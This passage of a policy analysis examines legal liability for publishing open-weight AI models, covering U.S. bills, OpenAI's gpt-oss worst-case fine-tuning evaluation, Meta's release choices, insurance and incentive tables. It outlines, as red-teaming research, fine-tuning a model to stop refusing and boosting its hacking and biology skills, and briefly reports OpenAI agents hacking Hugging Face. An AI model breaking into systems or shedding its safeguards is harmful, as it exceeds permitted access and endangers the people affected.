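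The reply is that the developer controls the decision to publish. Buytaert's own comparison with bars supports this. In many American states, a bar that serves a visibly drunk customer can be liable if the customer later injures someone. The bar does not control the customer's driving, but it does control whether to serve another drink. Buytaert accepts that a release is effectively irreversible, and that the developer of a model that greatly helped people cause a catastrophe might have no real control over it after publishing the weights. As of July 2026 he had seen no public evidence of an open-weight model that dangerous, but he thought there would eventually be one.

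So the two sides agree that a developer should be liable for a careless release, but disagree about what it must have known. If liability required actual knowledge, as Slater's phrase suggests, a developer could protect itself by testing less. A duty to find out what a careful developer would have found out avoids that problem. It also fits the control principle, because only the developer can test a model before its release.

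The control principle does not justify treating the developer as the manufacturer of every routinely fine-tuned copy. A developer can test its model's medical answers before release, but it cannot check the data that a stranger will use to fine-tune it two years later. The model bill's requirement of proximate cause reduces this problem, but the hardest cases would still have to be argued after the harm has occurred.

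Section 302 of the AI LEAD Act seems to breach the principle more clearly, since the clinic had no control over how the Chinese company trained its model. But the clinic chose the model, and could have chosen one from a developer that an American court can reach. The rule is harder to defend when it applies to a hobbyist who runs a free model for friends and cannot buy insurance.

### Other ways to deal with modifiers

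Legislators do not have to rely on injury suits. Williams and colleagues, who write mainly about the EU and Britain, compare three approaches and think governments may need to combine them.

Under the first approach, governments regulate modifiers directly, for instance by requiring them to register, test the altered model, replace any safeguards they have weakened and report incidents. Regulators could then act against the person who made a dangerous change. But there are thousands of modifiers, many of them small. At the time of the paper, Hugging Face hosted more than 900,000 models, many of which appeared to be modified versions of others. Someone who fine-tunes through an API may also lack the access needed to find or fix a problem, while someone who has the weights is better able to do both.

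The second approach puts the duties on the original developer. The developer might have to test how modifications could increase risk, leave an extra margin of safety for them, vet customers, or block fine-tuning above a certain amount of compute. This keeps the number of regulated companies small. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that many of these duties would be impractical for open models, because a developer cannot vet or cut off people who download its weights. They also warn that a developer could set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning that the rules forbid the developer from doing.

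The third approach adds no new regulation and relies on voluntary guidance or clearer tort law. Tort law can cover risks that no rule anticipated, but it applies only after someone is hurt, and injured people know much less about a model than its developer does. Legislators could offset that disadvantage by presuming that a particular party is responsible. The two American bills mostly take this third approach, although the model bill's list of defect factors would have courts consider many of the second approach's duties.

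In research that Williams and colleagues cite, most of the enhancement techniques studied raised a model's test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many by more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. A developer therefore has good reason to expect that its model will become more capable when others modify it, but little basis for predicting in what ways.

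Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance. They say any regulation of the original developers should also require them to consider likely modifications. If modified models still cause enough harm, governments could regulate the small group of modifiers who change an already regulated model and either knowingly weaken its safeguards significantly or have other reasons to think the risk may be unacceptable. These modifiers would have to register and show that they had not raised the risk too far or had reduced it again.

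This test depends on what the modifier knew, whereas the tests in both American bills depend on what the original developer could anticipate. It would cover the firm in the dosage example if the developer had warned against medical fine-tuning. It would also cover the stranger in the misuse example, but that person would not register, so the original developer's duties matter more for deliberate wrongdoers.

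### Newer proposals in Congress

Hawley has since turned to AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little supervision. On 30 September 2026 he chaired a Senate hearing about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. A witness testified that about 700 agents took part in the break-in, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act at around the same time.

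The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes separate criminal and civil liability for operators and developers. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could take both to court.

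Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley spoke of "reckless" design before the bill appeared. Recklessness normally means ignoring a known risk, while the "should have known" standard for developers is closer to negligence and much easier to prove.

A developer that publishes a model with strong hacking skills could fall under the new rule if no safeguard on the model would last. But the rule applies to developers of agents, and often one company publishes the model while another builds the agent. The existing Act lets some victims sue hackers, including for physical injury, but it bars civil suits for the negligent design of software. The worker in the misuse example could therefore use the new rule against a developer only if the amendment overrides that bar.

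Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act goes further. It would make developers liable for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, according to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue, which is what the worker needs. Paul Ohm, a law professor who testified at the hearing, also favours strict liability when agents cause injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure.

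The Trump administration prefers to rely on existing liability law. According to Stanciuc, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". That policy depends on tort rules that no American court has yet applied to published weights.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are negotiating a different kind of bill. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), it would give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, so it was unclear whether an injured person could sue over a breach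 of the duty.

Blocking a release would matter most for open-weight models, since the government could not recall the weights later. The draft would also override state AI laws. If those included liability laws, the draft could displace any state statute based on the Future of Life Institute's model. The AI LEAD Act would override state law only where the two conflict, and would let states give injured people stronger protection.

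## How liability enters the decision to publish weights

Meta and OpenAI have explained several of their decisions to publish or withhold a model's weights, mostly citing safety, competition, revenue and European regulation rather than the fear of paying damages. Liability may still have influenced these decisions. Companies get legal advice in confidence, and a company that fears lawsuits can truthfully describe its concern as one about safety. Outsiders can only infer liability's influence from what the companies do, and other explanations often fit those actions just as well.

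### What OpenAI tested before releasing gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to build the most dangerous version of the model that a capable outsider could make. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who understands machine learning and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but cannot train a comparable model from scratch.

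The researchers first fine-tuned the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained it further in two dangerous fields, using a web browser and specialist questions for biology and 264 exercises from security competitions for hacking. In these exercises, players break into a program or system to find a hidden piece of text.

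They compared the results with those of three Chinese open-weight models and of o3, one of OpenAI's closed models. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the "High" danger level in its safety policy. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

On OpenAI's four biology tests, the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the rest. In outside tests with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1. The extra training barely improved its hacking ability. In simulated computer networks, every model failed every time unless the researchers gave it hints.

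Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities that anyone could already download, but would not significantly advance them. They write that the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

The test used fairly small training sets and simple tools, so a better-equipped attacker might have got further. The researchers did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, which probably made those models look less dangerous than they were. They also warned that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level without any single release standing out.

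METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, but METR's table adds up to eight. OpenAI accepted only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether to publish the weights. The review also left out the possibility of a well-funded company heavily retraining the model and publishing the result for others to alter again.

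METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the review before publication.

### What the test could prove in court

OpenAI tested how much harm someone could do by maliciously modifying gpt-oss, compared the results with other open-weight models, and let outsiders criticise the method. If someone sued over an attack that used gpt-oss, OpenAI could offer the test as evidence that it had taken care. The comparison would also support the argument that the attacker could have used another open-weight model instead.

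A claimant could use the same test to prove foreseeability. OpenAI could hardly say it never expected anyone to remove the safeguards, since its own researchers had done so. But the test would weaken OpenAI's position only slightly, because developers that run no tests also know about the risk. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

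If a developer finds a dangerous ability in testing and publishes the weights anyway, the test report could support punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation when a defendant has recklessly disregarded a known risk. Ramakrishnan warns that liability can therefore discourage companies from investigating their products. Although developers have good reason to test when they expect a reassuring result, they have a reason to avoid testing when they suspect a serious problem.

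A claimant could use OpenAI's practice as evidence against other developers. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that a rigorous assessment of an open-weight release should include a reasonable range of feasible malicious modifications. Courts often treat industry practice as evidence of reasonable care, so a developer that skipped such a test would have to explain why. Skipping it becomes harder to justify as these tests become more common.

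In the misuse example, OpenAI could show the injured worker's lawyers that gpt-oss failed to break into the simulated networks even after extra training. That result would not help OpenAI against the patient in the dosage example, because the researchers tested for catastrophic abilities, not wrong advice to ordinary users. OpenAI would need other evidence that it took care with medical answers. The model card also says that other stakeholders will decide for themselves how to keep their systems safe. OpenAI could cite that sentence to shift blame to the firm that fine-tuned the model, but it is too general to warn anyone about a particular dosing error.

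### Open-weight releases in 2026

Developers cannot rely on the gpt-oss results for newer models. Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reports that Chinese open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, now rival the leading American systems. A careful developer would have to repeat the test on its own model, and the result might be much less reassuring.

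On 15 October 2026 Meta published the weights of a model with 816 billion parameters (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). The release included software support for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). This makes it very hard for Meta to argue that it did not foresee modifications. A claimant would want to know whether Meta had used similar tools to look for dangerous abilities before the release, as OpenAI did.

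Like Z.AI with GLM-5.3, Meta published the weights after a period in which it could have learned from hosted use. In August it said that developers would get access to Muse Spark 1.2, and two months later it published that version as Muse Spark Open. This kind of staged release complements OpenAI's test because it can reveal problems that testers did not think to look for, but a determined attacker may wait for the weights.

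Developers now also have some evidence of the benefits of publishing weights, which a court would weigh against the risks. Reuters reports that after a rogue OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, the company used a Chinese open-weight model to defend itself because closed models restricted cybersecurity work.

### Meta's reasons for withholding and publishing models

Meta's clearest geographical restriction arose from concerns about privacy law. In July 2024 it said it would not release its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because the regulatory environment was unpredictable. Its complaint was mainly about how data protection law applied to training on Europeans' data. The Llama 3.2 licence, published that September, gave no rights in the multimodal models to people living in the EU or companies based there, though Europeans could still use products that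 others had built with those models.

Meta's exclusion of Europeans from its multimodal models fits a dispute over training data much better than a concern about liability for injuries. Meta let Europeans download the text-only models in the same release, although a wrong answer from one of them could injure somebody just as badly. The exclusion also left Meta exposed to claims from Europeans injured by a product that contained a multimodal model.

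Meta had different reasons for its wider policy changes. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta must be "careful about what we choose to open source" (quoted in Transformer's *Does Zuck believe in superintelligence?*). Meta then started to prioritise proprietary models that it could charge for, according to The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision*. It launched the first of these, Muse Spark, in April 2026.

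In August 2026 Meta returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer, a small model that runs on a personal computer. Chan (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* that Zuckerberg argued that a few companies or governments should not control advanced AI and that the United States had to stay ahead of China. Three weeks later Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 and would not say whether it would publish the weights. Constantin (2026) links that decision to the EU AI Act in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Act's open-source exemptions do not cover the most capable models.

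By October, Meta was publishing the weights of one model, Muse Spark Open, and keeping a stronger one, Muse Wonder, to itself. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta's Alexandr Wang cited security and performance as reasons.

Fear of lawsuits could explain why Meta withheld its strongest model, but so could its wish to sell access to the model. Liability law also changed too little between April and August to explain Meta's return to open weights, whereas competition with Chinese developers is a direct explanation.

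Better evidence may come after 9 December 2026, when the EU's new product liability rules take effect. If liability affects decisions to publish weights, some developers may exclude Europe from their licences or leave publication to non-profits. The AI Act could cause similar changes, since the Commission began to enforce its rules for general-purpose models in August. The most informative cases would therefore be small, specialised models that fall under the product liability rules but not under those AI Act rules, because a sudden change in how companies release them would be hard to attribute to the AI Act.

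### Indemnities, disclaimers and insurance

Contracts provide more direct evidence that developers think about liability. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to defend paying business customers against certain copyright and other intellectual property claims. A company that downloads weights under the MIT or Apache 2.0 licence gets no such promise, and both licences disclaim liability.

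The difference matters less for injuries, because these indemnities generally do not cover claims by a patient who takes a wrong dose. They can also exclude modified models, as OpenAI's 2023 business terms did for claims arising from a customer's fine-tuning. Neither an indemnity nor a disclaimer stops an injured outsider from suing the developer.

Apache 2.0 lets anyone who redistributes a model sell a warranty or indemnity with it, provided they do so on their own behalf and protect the original developer from any claims that result from the promise. A cloud company could therefore offer customers who use an open-weight model the kind of protection that OpenAI offers, and bear the cost itself. The developer could then publish the weights without paying for that protection.

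Some insurers want to avoid these risks altogether. Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Under one of them, a business's general liability policy doesn't cover bodily injury or property damage arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader AI exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes.

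These exclusions apply whether or not the model's weights are public, so they do not directly favour either kind of release. But they could leave the pharmacy app in the dosage example without insurance, which would give the patient more reason to pursue the developer. A developer can require its API customers to carry suitable insurance, but it cannot require this of people who use weights published under an ordinary open licence.

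### Why the riskier release may carry less liability

Ramakrishnan describes a perverse incentive in cases of deliberate misuse. Publishing the weights may increase the danger, but without usage logs victims will find it harder to prove that the attacker used that developer's model. A developer that publishes may therefore cause more harm but pay less in damages.

A developer's expected liability is the probability of harm, multiplied by the probability that a victim can prove which model the attacker used, multiplied by the damages. This table uses invented numbers and the assumption that the developer must pay whenever the victim can prove which model it was.

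| | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a serious attack | 2% | 6% |
| Probability of proof | 60% | 10% |
| Damages | $50 million | $50 million |
| Expected harm to victims | $1 million | $3 million |
| Expected liability | $600,000 | $300,000 |

Here publishing triples the expected harm but halves the expected liability. This incentive to publish disappears if victims of the published model can prove their case at least 20 percent of the time, because the expected liability is then at least $600,000.

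Under negligence, a victim must also show that the developer was careless, so a court can correct the incentive to publish. Suppose a jury would find the developer careless in 25 percent of provable cases if the developer hosted the model, and in 75 percent if it published the weights. The expected liability is then $150,000 for hosting and $225,000 for publishing. Ramakrishnan counts this as an advantage of negligence over strict liability. But with these numbers, negligence corrects the incentive only if the jury is more than twice as likely to find carelessness in publishing as in hosting. A jury that considers most releases reasonable would leave the incentive in place.

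Nobody has measured these probabilities for real models. The advantage may be smaller in practice because large models often need rented servers, whose owners may have records. These records could become less common, since Meta advertises that Muse Spark Open runs on a desktop Mac. Missing logs can also hurt a developer. If the police find its model on an attacker's computer, the developer has no logs showing that the model refused to help or that the attacker used something else.

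The incentive is strongest when only a criminal knows which model caused the harm. It is much weaker in the dosage example, because the pharmacy app's owner knows which model the app runs.

### When the damages exceed what a developer owns

A developer also has less reason to prevent a catastrophe if the damages would far exceed its assets. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a company worth $5 billion that can choose among three levels of safety measures for a model that might cause $200 billion of damage. The last column adds the cost of the measures to the company's own expected loss, assuming that it is always liable but can never pay more than it owns.

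| Safety measures | Cost | Risk of catastrophe | Expected harm to others | Total expected cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive measures are best for society as a whole because they prevent far more harm than they cost. But the company saves money by choosing the basic ones.

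Ramakrishnan argues that negligence improves the incentive because a careful company has a chance of paying nothing. If a court would accept the advanced measures as reasonable, they cost the company $50 million in total, less than the $60 million for the basic ones. The comprehensive measures cost $200 million even if they remove all liability, so a company that cared only about money would never choose them, whatever the court required. For the worst risks of publishing weights, the threat of damages is too weak under either rule.

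### Documentation, risk frameworks and better evidence

Chae and colleagues want developers to publish a standard safety card with each model. The card would list the earlier models that shaped the new one, explain how the developer trained its safety behaviour, and report tests under realistic attack. At present, a company may not know that a model was trained on another model's answers and may have inherited that model's weaknesses. Chae and colleagues found practically no relationship between how often people download a model and how thoroughly its developer documents it, which suggests that customers do not demand this information.

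A safety card would help the patient in the dosage example. If the card listed poor results on medical questions, the firm that fine-tuned the model could not claim it had no warning. The card would do much less for the worker, because a description of the model does not show who used it. Developers may also write less on a card if they expect claimants to quote it, so the requirement would need to specify which tests they must report.

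Tse and colleagues propose a framework in which developers would set stricter danger thresholds for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because a host can still catch some misuse after release. Developers would consider where people might use the model, who might misuse it, what it would enable them to do, and how well society could withstand the harm. A court could use the framework as evidence of what careful developers do, even though it is voluntary and one of its authors, Z.AI, publishes models itself.

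Stricter thresholds would help only if outsiders could check them. METR says developers should ideally publish their thresholds and not change them for each new model. A developer that did this could not easily decide that a bad result was acceptable after seeing it. If it published the model anyway, a claimant would have clear evidence that it had broken its own rule.

Technical tools might make up for some of the missing logs. Casper and colleagues list methods for tracing models and studying their real-world use among the main research needs for open weights. In the invented example, tools that raised the probability of proof from 10 to 25 percent would increase the expected liability for publishing to $750,000, more than for hosting. But Tse and colleagues point out that people can remove identifying marks from a model's output by fine-tuning the model or editing its weights. Such tools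 would therefore identify careless attackers more reliably than skilled ones.

Courts could also relax the proof they require. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women said that a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy had injured them, but they could not identify which company had made it. California's Supreme Court allowed them to recover from manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. That approach worked because the manufacturers had sold essentially the same drug. AI models differ greatly in what they can do, and a model's share of downloads is a poor measure of its share of attacks. A court that divided liability by market share could make a developer pay for an attack its model was incapable of.

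Ramakrishnan concludes that liability is not enough and that government bodies or neutral experts should have the power to check how developers investigate and reduce risks. These checks would not depend on a victim proving which model an attacker used, and they could take place before the weights were public. METR's review of gpt-oss was a voluntary step in this direction, but OpenAI chose its scope and kept the thresholds secret. An official reviewer would need access to those thresholds and the authority to consider whether the developer should publish the weights.
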